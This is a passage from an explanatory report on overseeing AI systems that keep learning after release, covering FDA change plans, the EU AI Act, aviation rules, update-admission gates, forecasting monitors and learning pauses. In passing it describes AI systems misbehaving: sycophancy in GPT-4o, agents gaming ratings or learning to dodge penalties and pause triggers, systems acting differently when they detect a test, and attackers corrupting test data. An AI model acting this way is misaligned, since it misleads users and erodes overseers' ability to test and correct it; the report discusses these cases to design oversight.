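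An unchanged system can face conditions it wasn't tested for. In one of Shajari's examples, evaluators have tested an agent for live trading on the assumption that price volatility stays within a certain range. The market then crashes. The agent's weights, memory and tools haven't changed, but the evaluators' evidence no longer covers the conditions it faces. A gate on learning would do nothing, whereas a control on authority could limit the agent to small simulated orders that a person must approve. The control must also handle orders already on their way. Shajari gives each approval a version number, so the software that checks orders before they reach the broker can reject any that were approved before the agent's authority changed.

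The task can change too. Zhang and Zhang point out that a coding agent takes on more consequential work when it moves from editing files to releasing them, even if no part of the agent has changed. The operator needs to decide whether the agent may release software at all, so permission to learn is the wrong control here.

Gates also let some bad updates through. If a gate stops 80% of them and an action check blocks 90% of the harmful actions that result from the rest, only 2% of the original harm remains. The reduction is this large only if both controls can detect the harm. The action check blocks none of the flattering adviser's harmful actions, so 20% of the harm remains.

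### Matching the control to the system

An action check is enough when software can recognise every serious effect before it happens and the system can't do much damage by choosing badly among the actions it is still allowed. A warehouse robot that moves boxes inside a fenced area can learn its own routes if a separate controller limits its speed and force and stops it when someone enters. Some of its routes will be slow, but the operator can tolerate the delays.

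Restricting learning is enough when a system's only important output is a judgement and someone else decides what to do with it. A model that scores X-rays for a radiologist makes no payments and issues no commands that need checking, so its safety depends on whether the scores are right. The hospital should test each new version and watch for changes in its patients.

Many agents need both controls because they give advice and act on it. If the health adviser could order prescriptions, an action check could enforce a list of drugs and maximum doses, but only a test of the adviser's judgement could reveal that it had begun recommending sleeping pills to everyone who asked. Shajari describes how the two controls could work in sequence. An evaluator first decides whether a learned change may become active, and the system then decides what authority the new version should have. Until both steps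 are complete, the new version stays in quarantine or a restricted environment so that it can't act on approvals given to the old one.

An action check can also change whether a gate is worth its delay. In the earlier break-even example, a check that blocked three-quarters of the errors from a bad update would cut them from 20,000 to 5,000, so a four-week review would then cause more errors than it prevented. The operator could shorten the review and limit it to faults the action check can't detect.

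A regulator can ask an operator to list the serious harms its system could cause and name the control that would stop each one. The operator can point to a payment limit as the control on unauthorised payments. Limits like this won't stop bad advice that breaks no rule about what the system may say, so the operator will usually have to point to a test of the system and to someone with the power to keep a failing version out of use.

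## Setting out permitted changes in advance

A regulator can avoid much of the review delay by approving a class of updates before they exist. The developer writes a change plan that describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the limits each must stay within. Once the regulator accepts the plan, the developer can release any update that fits it without asking again. In the earlier break-even example, the delay from a four-week review caused an average of 196 errors per update. If the developer only had to run a pre-agreed one-day test, the delay would cause an average of 7.

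The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed scheme of this kind. It calls the document that sets out the permitted changes a predetermined change control plan.

### From locked algorithms to change plans

The FDA traditionally evaluates a device once and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). If a manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it usually has to make a new submission and wait for a decision. This works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker could improve every few months.

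In a discussion paper of April 2019, the FDA distinguished "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use, while an adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour as it learns from new data. The AI devices the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked. Locked algorithms are a narrower category than frozen models, since a chatbot with frozen weights can still answer the same question differently each time.

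The discussion paper proposed that manufacturers state in advance which changes they planned and how they would control them. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance in December 2024 and a new edition on 18 August 2025, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The guidance now places locked and adaptive devices at two ends of a range, from a device that its manufacturer updates once a year or less to one that adapts continuously to the data it receives in use.

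### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the fullest account of what a plan should contain. It divides the plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment, and the 2025 edition keeps these three parts.

The description of modifications lists the planned changes, which the FDA recommends limiting to a small number of specific ones that the manufacturer can verify. A manufacturer might retrain a model on more data of the same kind, accept images from more makes of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients the device already covers. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will apply the updates automatically, and whether every hospital will get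 the same version. If not, it explains which local conditions justify the different versions.

The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data out of the new version's development. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so small losses can't add up unnoticed. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test if it can show that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. A regulator should watch how often manufacturers use this exception, because they have a motive to find such causes when they want to release an update.

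In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how one change could affect another, and estimates the effect of making all of them. Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. For example, the manufacturer might retrain a heart monitor to ignore brief disturbances, which would reduce false alarms. If it also extended the software to a sensor that records real emergencies as brief disturbances, the monitor could miss those emergencies.

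The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it finds faults in the plan that the manufacturer can't resolve, it may authorise the device without the plan. Once it has authorised both, it does not intend to review the changes made under the plan, although the manufacturer must summarise them in any later submission. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is equivalent to an existing product. They must compare it with the version of that product that the FDA reviewed, not with one that has since changed under a plan. Changes that only the manufacturer has checked therefore can't become the standard for other products until the FDA has cleared them in a later submission.

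The FDA will consider plans in which software applies updates without anyone checking each one. It regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit what the automatic updates may do. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of a model.

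### Changes that fall outside the plan

The FDA's guidance includes hypothetical examples of changes that a manufacturer's plan would not cover. In one, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and the plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms. After retraining on new data, the manufacturer finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan doesn't include this function, and the protocol has no method for testing predictions, so the company needs a new submission before it can offer it.

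In another example, the plan allows a company to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings so that it works better for patients with a particular condition. The company follows the plan until it has to establish the right answers for its test by a different method. It then needs a new submission, even though the plan lists the retraining, because the FDA accepted the retraining only with the original test.

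Although the guidance isn't binding, manufacturers must follow the law behind it. If a manufacturer releases a significant change that departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. A manufacturer can make fewer changes than the plan allows, or make a new submission instead of using the plan.

### A plan for a chest X-ray tool

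Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious images to the top of a radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every X-ray. The company wants to retrain the software as hospitals send more images, and it agrees on a plan for this with a regulator. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Term | What the plan allows or requires |
|---|---|
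| Permitted change | Retraining every three months on new X-rays of adults, taken on types of machine the software already covers |
| What stays the same | The software looks only for collapsed lungs and only reorders the queue |
| Performance floor | It detects at least 90% of collapsed lungs, wrongly flags at most 15% of other X-rays, and detects no less than two percentage points below the original version |
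| Subgroup test | It detects at least 85% of collapsed lungs on images from fixed machines and at least 85% on images from portable machines |
| Stop condition | If it misses more than 15% of collapsed lungs in any month, the company restores the previous version and suspends updates until the regulator has reviewed the cause |

The company retrains the software and tests it on 5,000 X-rays that its developers have never seen, of which 1,000 show a collapsed lung. The new version wrongly flags 11% of the other 4,000, which meets the floor's requirement on false alarms. Its detection results are as follows.

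| Type of machine | Collapsed lungs in the test | Original version detects | New version detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 800 | 744 (93%) | 771 (96%) |
| Portable | 200 | 176 (88%) | 164 (82%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 935 (93.5%) |

The overall figure has improved, but the plan doesn't allow the company to release this version. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and the new version misses 12 more collapsed lungs among these patients. The company might want to use the new version for fixed machines and keep the old one for portable machines, but it would need a plan that permitted two versions, because the regulator has assessed only one version running everywhere.

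The stop condition covers problems that the test can't reveal. For example, a hospital might install new image-processing software a week after the update, when all the test images have already been taken. The company can learn of the resulting errors because radiologists read every image. But if the radiologists come to trust the queue and look less carefully at the images near the bottom, they will miss some of the same collapsed lungs as the software. The recorded miss rate will then be too low, and the stop condition may never apply. The regulator could require a second radiologist to reread a random sample of the X-rays that the software didn't flag.

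This plan removes most of the delay but keeps the test. The regulator considers the pass marks and the choice of subgroups before the first update, and each later update waits only for the company to run the test. However, the plan can't speed up the collection of right answers. A radiologist can usually recognise a collapsed lung the same day, whereas the outcomes that the lung-transplant model predicts take a year to arrive.

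### A plan in use

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real change plan for Fibresolve, software that reads CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors who can't diagnose it from a scan may have to remove lung tissue, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised Fibresolve together with the plan in 2024. Some of the researchers work for the software's manufacturer.

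The first version used only the scan. For the second, the company added another neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If nobody has measured a patient's lung capacity, the software uses the first version. Under the plan, the new version had to detect more than 30% of cases and correctly rule out the disease in more than 80% of patients without it. The company also had to show that neither figure was ten or more percentage points lower than in the first version.

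The group ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The second version detected 44.6% of the cases and the first 41.0%. The second correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, compared with 86.6% for the first. These gains could be due to chance, but the results excluded a ten-point loss, so the update passed.

Although the company made a large internal change to the system, a fairly simple test could still compare the two versions. Fibresolve gives a yes-or-no answer about one disease, and the diagnoses used to check its answers were unusually reliable because surgeons had taken tissue from nearly 95% of the 300 patients. A regulator can approve such a change without understanding how the new network works.

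Much also depends on the plan's pass marks. The ten-point margin is less strict than it sounds, because the first version detected only 41% of cases, so a loss of ten points would mean missing nearly a quarter of the patients it had found. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues looked for differences between groups of patients but describe these checks as exploratory. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good. The company had also used the same 300 patients to validate the first version. If it keeps reusing them, it may gradually select versions that happen to suit those patients, a risk the FDA asks manufacturers to address.

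The company trained Fibresolve's new network on the data it had collected for the first version, not on patients who came later, so this is not an example of learning after deployment. The case is evidence that a plan can work for a deliberate redesign, but a device that retrains itself on each hospital's patients would be a harder test.

### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use change plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a search of FDA databases by Patryk Dabek and colleagues. Of the 794 AI devices they found that were authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had plans. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

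There appears to be no published count of devices that learn in use. The 43 plans don't provide one, since a company may use a plan only to retrain a model by hand or support a new camera. But 5.4% is probably close to an upper limit for this group. A device whose learning could significantly affect safety would need either a plan or a new submission for each change, and a manufacturer could hardly make a submission every time a device learned something.

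Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a missed opportunity and conclude that some barriers remain unidentified. Inexperience doesn't seem to be the main one, since manufacturers with very different amounts of experience had obtained plans. Some companies may not intend to make significant changes, and others may not want to spend months specifying updates they might never release. A significant update to any of the other 751 devices still generally requires a new submission, so change plans have removed little of the delay so far. The FDA still intends to expand their use. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports in *AI as health care* that the agency's priorities for 2026 include final guidance on plans for medical devices in general.

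### The EU's rule for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help diagnose disease. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

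*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this record must be. One provider might write that it will "retrain the model periodically to improve accuracy", while another might list its data sources, pass marks and subgroups. If an authority accepted the vaguer version, the exception would cover almost anything the system learned. The paper adds that the Act's idea of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules, so a manufacturer has to satisfy two tests that don't match. It treats the FDA's scheme as the best-developed model for what the record should contain. In 2023 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles, under which a manufacturer should define planned changes clearly and be able to verify them.

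A larger difference from the American scheme is that the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring. It can therefore both write its own change plan and approve it. This meets the definition of permission used here, because the provider is not the system, but it offers much less protection than a decision by an outside regulator.

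Article 15(4) adds a duty that no list of permitted changes would satisfy. If a high-risk system continues to learn, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants and then learns from which of them employers interview. Employers mostly interview people near the top of the list, so their choices appear to confirm the tool's rankings. Any bias in the rankings would grow even if the provider retrained the tool exactly as planned. A plan for such a tool could require employers to interview some applicants regardless of rank.

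These rules have not yet been tested in practice. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, and they will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Aviation's stricter line

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes between systems that have finished learning and those that are still learning. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, "learned AI" stays the same while it operates. A company may record data from flights and use it to train a better version, but each new version must go through safety assurance before it flies. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often companies can update their systems, and it wants assurance methods that are proportionate to the revision.

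"Learning AI" keeps changing during operation, so nobody can assess every version. The FAA concludes that any assurance would have to cover the learning itself, either as part of the learning process or during operation. It considers this a research topic and mentions active monitoring and recurrent certification as possible future requirements. It also proposes gaining experience with AI in general on experimental aircraft and small drones before trusting it on passenger flights.

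The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules. It published technical guidance on machine learning in March 2024, and *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists a further issue of that guidance among its plans. EASA has since proposed formal rules. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, an article from the news site Unmanned Airspace, reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and that the agency will later extend it to reinforcement learning and generative AI. These terms describe how a model learns rather than when, so they leave open whether a model could keep learning in flight, and the article mentions no rules for that.

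The FDA is therefore more open to automatic updates than the FAA. One likely reason is that a doctor often reviews a device's output before it affects the patient, as the radiologist does in the X-ray example, whereas a flight-control system may act within a fraction of a second. The FDA also asks for boundaries that a manufacturer can state and test in advance. If a company could specify equally clear boundaries for an aircraft system, the two agencies might differ less than they appear to.

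### Listing changes to a general-purpose system

Change plans work best when a system has only a few possible outputs and somebody can find out which were right. A chatbot can produce text on any subject, and much of it has no agreed right answer. The FDA's plans have not been tried on such systems. As of June 2026, the agency did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

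Another difficulty is that a plan describes what the developer intends, but changing a general-purpose model may have effects elsewhere. A plan to "retrain the model to write code that users accept" could miss effects outside coding. The training on insecure code described earlier, for example, made GPT-4o hostile on unrelated subjects. In the FDA's hypothetical example, the patient monitor gained one unplanned ability, which its maker noticed. A large model could gain or lose many abilities in one update, and no developer can check them all.

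A regulator could list forbidden effects instead of permitted changes. The plan might allow any update that doesn't make the model comply with more harmful requests, flatter users more often or reveal one customer's data to another. This would give the developer more freedom, and it would have stopped some of the failures described earlier. But the list would cover only effects that somebody had thought of. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o, so sycophancy would probably not have been on the list.

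The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI relies on risk reports rather than a list of permitted changes. Providers that sign it must report why they consider the serious risks of their most advanced models acceptable, and must update the report if they have reason to think a change has materially undermined that justification. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Providers therefore don't have to predict every update, but they must notice when the old justification no longer holds. The code also fits poorly with a model that learns every day, because each day's learning may look too small to be a material change.

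A regulator could also approve the learning process. A plan could fix the data sources, the reward, the tests and the amount of learning between tests, while leaving open what the system learns. Approving the controlling component in Dupoux and colleagues' design would be much the same. The FAA also thinks that assurance of learning AI would require approving the learning process, but it doesn't yet have a method for doing so.

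Plans for parts of a system are more practical. The retailer's customer-service agent could have a plan for delivery deadlines that lets it copy a date from the warehouse's page into the help index, provided that separate software confirms that the dates match and that nothing else in the entry has changed. The plan would not let the agent rewrite its own prompt. Cursor's Tab, which only suggests edits, could have a plan that permits frequent retraining as long as users accept at least a set share of its suggestions and no more than a set share have known security faults. Composer would be harder to cover because it carries out whole tasks and can fail in many more ways.

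If a regulator demanded one plan for an entire general-purpose model, the developer would have to write a list of changes either so broad that it permitted almost anything or so narrow that it excluded most useful updates. The regulator can check whether a plan is too broad by asking the developer to describe a tempting update that it would rule out. For the X-ray tool, the company could point to the version that found more collapsed lungs overall but missed more of them in bedridden patients. If the developer can't give an example, the plan is too broad to approve.

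## Testing an update before it is admitted

An update must pass the tests in its change plan before it reaches users. The basic procedure is the same for new weights and for a saved skill. The system proposes a candidate, and the operator keeps it separate from the version in use. Software outside the system scores both versions on held-out data (examples with known answers that were not used for training). The software then admits or rejects the candidate, logs the decision and keeps the old version for rollback.

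Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, survey agents that learn from their own programming work and write the procedure as an update rule. Let *A*(*t*) be the agent after *t* rounds of adaptation, including its memory, skills, tools, surrounding software and weights. Each task produces a record of what the agent did, *τ*(*t*), and feedback such as test results, *f*(*t*). A learning mechanism *U* turns these into a candidate,

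*C* = *U*(*A*(*t*), *τ*(*t*), *f*(*t*)).

If the gate accepts the candidate, *A*(*t* + 1) = *C*. Otherwise *A*(*t* + 1) = *A*(*t*), and the agent carries on unchanged.

The rule doesn't specify the grounds for accepting an update. Success on the task that prompted it isn't enough. Suppose CodeBot gets a failing program to work by restarting a server, then saves the bad lesson that it should restart the server whenever a test fails. Zhou and colleagues point out that a failed repair can also contain a useful diagnosis. They recommend comparing the updated agent with an unchanged copy, under the same conditions and on held-out tasks, and reporting what got worse as well as what improved. If developers use related tasks to create updates, choose between them and report the final result, an agent that has only adapted to those tasks will appear to have improved more generally.

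### The admission procedure in SoftModel

*SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes a gate in enough detail for an engineer to build one. Xie, an independent researcher, works with small neural networks, most only kilobytes in size, that keep learning in use and can add units to themselves. A large language model can teach and operate each network through a set of tools. Each network has a working version, which is free to learn anything, and a committed version, which answers users.

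When the operator asks to commit the working version, the software scores both the committed version and the working version on the most recent held-out examples. It rescores the committed version each time because an old score may no longer reflect how well that version performs. The software promotes the working version only if its score is strictly higher, and otherwise leaves the committed version unchanged. The log records both scores.

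Testing only on recent examples prevents outdated ones from blocking a correct update. Suppose a retailer extends its returns period from 14 days to 30, and half of the held-out questions date from before the change. The old and updated versions each get only the half that matches their policy right, so they tie, and the gate rejects the correct update. But a small set of recent examples gives a less precise score and may miss rare but serious faults. An operator could keep a separate, permanent set of safety tests for such faults.

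This procedure guarantees that no promoted version scored below the one it replaced on the evidence used at the time. Xie names two weaknesses in that evidence. If the system makes many attempts against the same examples, a candidate will eventually pass by luck. The evidence may also be corrupt, because whoever teaches the network can also add held-out examples. An attacker could get a worse network promoted by tricking the language model into adding false answers to those examples and teaching the network to match them. A system that supplies its own held-out data comes close to approving its own updates. Xie recommends that a separate party supply the data whenever the operator can't be assumed honest.

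### SoftModel's gate in use

Xie fixed the pass marks before running the experiments and reported the failures. The networks are tiny and most of the data is artificial, so the figures won't carry over to a chatbot, but any operator could make the mistakes revealed by these experiments.

One network had to sort sequences into categories while new categories kept arriving. The gate rejected nearly every proposal to enlarge the network. The rejections were correct, because brief training on one kind of example had damaged the candidates before they were tested. Two hundred steps of this training cut accuracy across all categories from 31.4% to 16.9%. An operator who saw only the rejections might have concluded that enlarging the network was useless, when the problem was how the software prepared the candidates.

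The gate admitted one enlargement. Midway through the run, the enlarged network scored 57%, against 47% for a comparison network with the same training. Its accuracy fell to 18% as more categories arrived, and it finished at 37%, against 57% for the comparison network. A test before admission couldn't have revealed this problem, because the data that exposed it didn't exist yet.

On a public record of daily temperatures, where conditions were stable and growth was unnecessary, an early version of the gate admitted eight enlargements, all of which did harm. Xie then made the gate more cautious, and over five runs it admitted and kept only four enlargements. But the more cautious gate also stopped useful growth. On data that kept changing, the learning network now beat a fixed-size network in one run out of five, down from three.

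For the next version, Xie let each candidate learn alongside the version in use, on the same data, and promoted it at the first scheduled check where it scored higher. The software could still demote a network after promoting it. With the temperature data, the software kept one promotion in each of the five runs, and four of those five did no harm. On the sorting task, however, promoted networks scored worse in the exam. The gate and the later check both used a different measure of error from the exam, so both missed the harm.

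Rollback also failed once, when a second promotion arrived while the first was still on trial and the software overwrote the saved copy. A badly broken network went into service with an error score of 11.38. After Xie made further promotions wait until the trial had ended, the score was 0.65. An operator who relies on rollback should therefore protect the saved version from later updates until the trial is over.

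Waiting for proof delays the benefit of a good update, as a four-week review does. Zhou and colleagues describe the same trade-off for coding agents, which can reuse a lesson immediately, on little evidence, or wait for a broader test. Xie's longest runs, of 600,000 examples, were long enough to make up for the delay. The networks went through 15 to 19 promotions and overtook a fixed-size network in four out of five runs, though they ended more than four times as large.

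### How repeated approval goes wrong

A test that works well once can fail when a system keeps submitting updates. Suppose a useless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 useless updates passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

If an operator tests 100 useless updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, five will pass on average. The operator could make each test stricter, so that a useless update has only a 0.05% chance of passing. The chance that any of the 100 passes then falls to about 4.9%. But to keep an 80% chance of recognising a real improvement of a given size, the operator would need nearly three times as many test questions.

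SoftModel's rule is much looser than either test because it requires no minimum margin. A candidate that is no better overall but makes different mistakes would win on a small set of questions almost half the time. Xie suggests that operators set a margin, limit the number of attempts on the same examples, and replace the examples regularly.

Small permitted losses can add up. An operator might accept an update that is up to 0.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor, perhaps because it is faster. After 20 such updates, a system's accuracy could fall from 90% to 80%. Comparing each update with the original version instead would keep accuracy at 89.5% or above, but a system that had improved to 96% could still fall back to 89.5%. Comparing each update with the best version approved so far would keep that system at 95.5% or above.

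These limits assume exact measurement. Suppose two versions are equally accurate, but on 4% of questions one is right and the other wrong. With 1,000 questions, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.63 points, which is larger than the loss the operator is trying to prevent. Reducing the standard error to 0.16 points takes 16,000 questions.

Medical statisticians call this gradual loss "bio-creep". It can happen when a company shows that its new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and the next company then compares its own drug with the new one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears.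 They counted an update as acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one rose.

In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update could pass when compared with its predecessor, but every two consecutive updates together lost 1.25 points on both measures. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In the third, the manufacturer kept retraining the same model on more data. The table gives average sensitivity over 50 runs; specificity followed a similar pattern.

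| Approval policy | Slowly worsening updates, final version | Updates that improve and worsen in turn, final version | Retraining on more data, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
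| Compare with every approved version and limit errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing it with the original prevented bio-creep, but allowed about five points of later gains to be lost in the second simulation. The strictest policy did well in both. In the third simulation, its final version was almost as good as the one produced by approving every update, but it took longer to reach that level, so patients would have had a less sensitive test in the meantime.

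The strictest policy also deals with lucky passes. It gives the test of each update *t* a small allowance, *α*(*t*), for the chance of a wrong approval, and keeps the total for recent tests within a fixed limit:

sum of *α*(*t*) over the last 15 steps ≤ 0.2.

The expected number of wrong approvals in any such period is then at most 0.2. As old tests drop out of the period, their allowance becomes available for new ones. A variant also restores some of the allowance when a version proves better than an earlier benchmark. Approval alone doesn't restore any, because a manufacturer could then regain allowance by switching back and forth between two equivalent models.

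The limit applies to each period, so wrong approvals can still accumulate over years. Feng and colleagues concede that none of their policies can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

The guarantees also depend on the ranking of versions staying fairly stable. When Feng and colleagues simulated versions that kept changing places in the ranking, the strict policy averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for leaving the original unchanged. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies how to design approval policies for data that shifts over time. An operator who expects such shifts should at least keep testing the original alongside the current version, because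 the original may become better again.

### Systems that learn separately for each user

This kind of gate needs a manageable number of candidates and a test that covers what they do. Suppose a million users each have a personal version of a chatbot that learns once a day. Testing every new version on 1,000 questions would require a billion answers a day. If each user asks ten questions a day, that is 100 times as many answers as the service itself gives. Testing a random sample of versions would require far fewer answers and would show how common a fault is, but it wouldn't protect users whose versions weren't in the sample.

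The range of tasks also makes testing harder. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a system that learns a series of well-defined tasks can be given all its tests again after each step. Nobody has a complete set of tests for a general-purpose chatbot. They instead propose long trials that would track how a system's behaviour changes as it learns, which they call its trajectory.

Evaluators would run many copies of the system. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would switch off learning, so the system couldn't learn from the tests, and measure its abilities and tendencies. They would still have to watch for signs that the system recognises the trial and behaves differently because of it.

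For CodeBot, evaluators might simulate six months of work with 500 programming teams and count how many copies start to skip security checks. If none did, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.6%. Among 100,000 real teams, that would still allow up to about 600 unsafe copies. The estimate is valid only if the simulated teams resemble the real ones, and it doesn't cover attackers who search for a harmful path.

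The trials would also supply training data for the forecasting monitors. Each training example would combine the system's starting state, the interactions that followed, and its measured behaviour afterwards. An output filter can block a harmful answer once the system produces it, but a forecasting monitor might warn that a user's version will probably stop refusing certain requests within three weeks. Pacchiardi and colleagues want the monitor to include an uncertainty estimate with each forecast and flag any version that is becoming hard to predict. In the example they cite, a statistical model predicted how a language model's behaviour would change as evidence built up in its context, but this covers only learning within a session.

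### Why forecasts may fail

Forecasting is difficult if small differences in experience lead to large differences in behaviour. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small initial difference *δ*(0) between two states grows roughly as

*δ*(*t*) ≈ *δ*(0)e^(*λt*),

where a positive *λ*, called a Lyapunov exponent, sets the rate of growth. Suppose the difference between two copies of CodeBot doubles every week. A difference of 0.1% would reach 10% in about six and a half weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would add only about three weeks to a useful forecast. Randomness in the system's answers doesn't remove the problem, since random systems can amplify small differences too.

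A learning system may also have several stable end states, and trials may reveal only some of them. Suppose one copy of a customer-service agent learns early on that refunds earn high ratings, like the agent described earlier, and each good rating strengthens its habit of granting them. Another copy starts with a note about checking orders and develops careful habits. If every simulated customer leads the agent towards careful habits, evaluators won't discover the other outcome. User feedback can make either habit harder to change, and a copy that an attacker has pushed into a harmful state may stay there after the attack ends.

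Pacchiardi and colleagues argue from theory that both problems are plausible, but leave the question of how common they are to experiments. Two trials that start almost identically and then diverge can show that a system is sensitive to small differences, and one unexpected outcome can reveal another end state. But no number of reassuring trials can prove that neither problem exists under untested conditions. A regulator should therefore treat such trials as evidence about the conditions they covered, and ask how the operator will detect use outside them.

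### Limits on experience and automatic pauses

A developer can design a system to learn more predictably. One suggestion is a "contractive" update rule, which shrinks the differences between copies that receive the same experience. If each update reduces the difference by 10%, about a third of it remains after ten updates. Rewarding a system for curiosity would tend to make it more sensitive to small differences, though curiosity might also help it leave a bad state. Rewarding it for avoiding surprises would make it steadier but could trap it in a bad state.

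Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a limit on accumulated experience, which would depend on how long forecasts stay reliable. If forecasts for CodeBot are reliable for 200 sessions but not for 300, the operator could stop it from learning after 200 and require a new evaluation before it continues. The limit should count experience as well as time, because one team may use CodeBot more in a day than another does in a month. Some users would lose useful learning, and the operator would have to decide whether to keep the old lessons or start again from the tested version.

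A circuit-breaker could pause learning before that limit if forecasts fail or a monitor detects that the system is approaching unfamiliar behaviour. A pause leaves earlier lessons in place, so if those lessons may be harmful, the software should also restore a tested version. The operator then needs more than the latest backup, since the fault may have started several updates earlier. The pause must also be outside the system's control. Otherwise the system could learn to avoid whatever triggers it, much as Composer learned to avoid edits that might earn a penalty.

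Someone might exploit pauses by feeding a system strange inputs just to stop it from learning. For most products, this would do less damage than letting the system learn from those inputs. But it could be serious for a hospital system that must adapt to a new disease, so the operator should decide in advance who may restart learning and what evidence they need. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that all of these measures are voluntary and that market pressure won't lead every developer to adopt them.

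### Continuous auditing

An operator can also keep checking a system against its requirements after admitting an update. ETSI, a European standards organisation, calls this "continuous auditing-based conformity assessment" and sets out a method in its technical specification TS 104 008. The operator turns each requirement into something measurable, collects evidence from the system as it runs, and repeats the assessment at intervals or when the system changes. For a learning system, this could reveal a delayed failure like the one in Xie's sorting experiment, which no test at the time of admission could have caught.

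Turning requirements into measurements depends largely on judgement. Suppose a retailer requires its customer-service agent to treat customers fairly, whatever language they use. It could measure the share of valid refund claims the agent refuses in each language, and raise an alarm if any two languages differ by more than two percentage points. Software can calculate the difference every hour, but somebody has to decide which claims were valid, whether two points is an acceptable difference, and whether refunds are the right thing to measure. If the agent refused claims equally often in every language but gave Portuguese speakers worse explanations, it would still pass the audit.

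The retailer also has to judge how often to run the comparison. If it does so every hour and each run has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about seven false alarms a month. Staff who get used to dismissing them may also dismiss a real alarm. The retailer could wait for several bad results in a row before it pauses learning, but the agent would keep refusing valid claims in the meantime.

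## Assigning responsibility and enforcing the requirement

An update that fails its tests can still reach users if nobody has the power to block it. That power could belong to the developer, the operator, the user, an outside auditor or a regulator. These parties know different things about an update, and some of them profit from approving it.

### Who could grant permission

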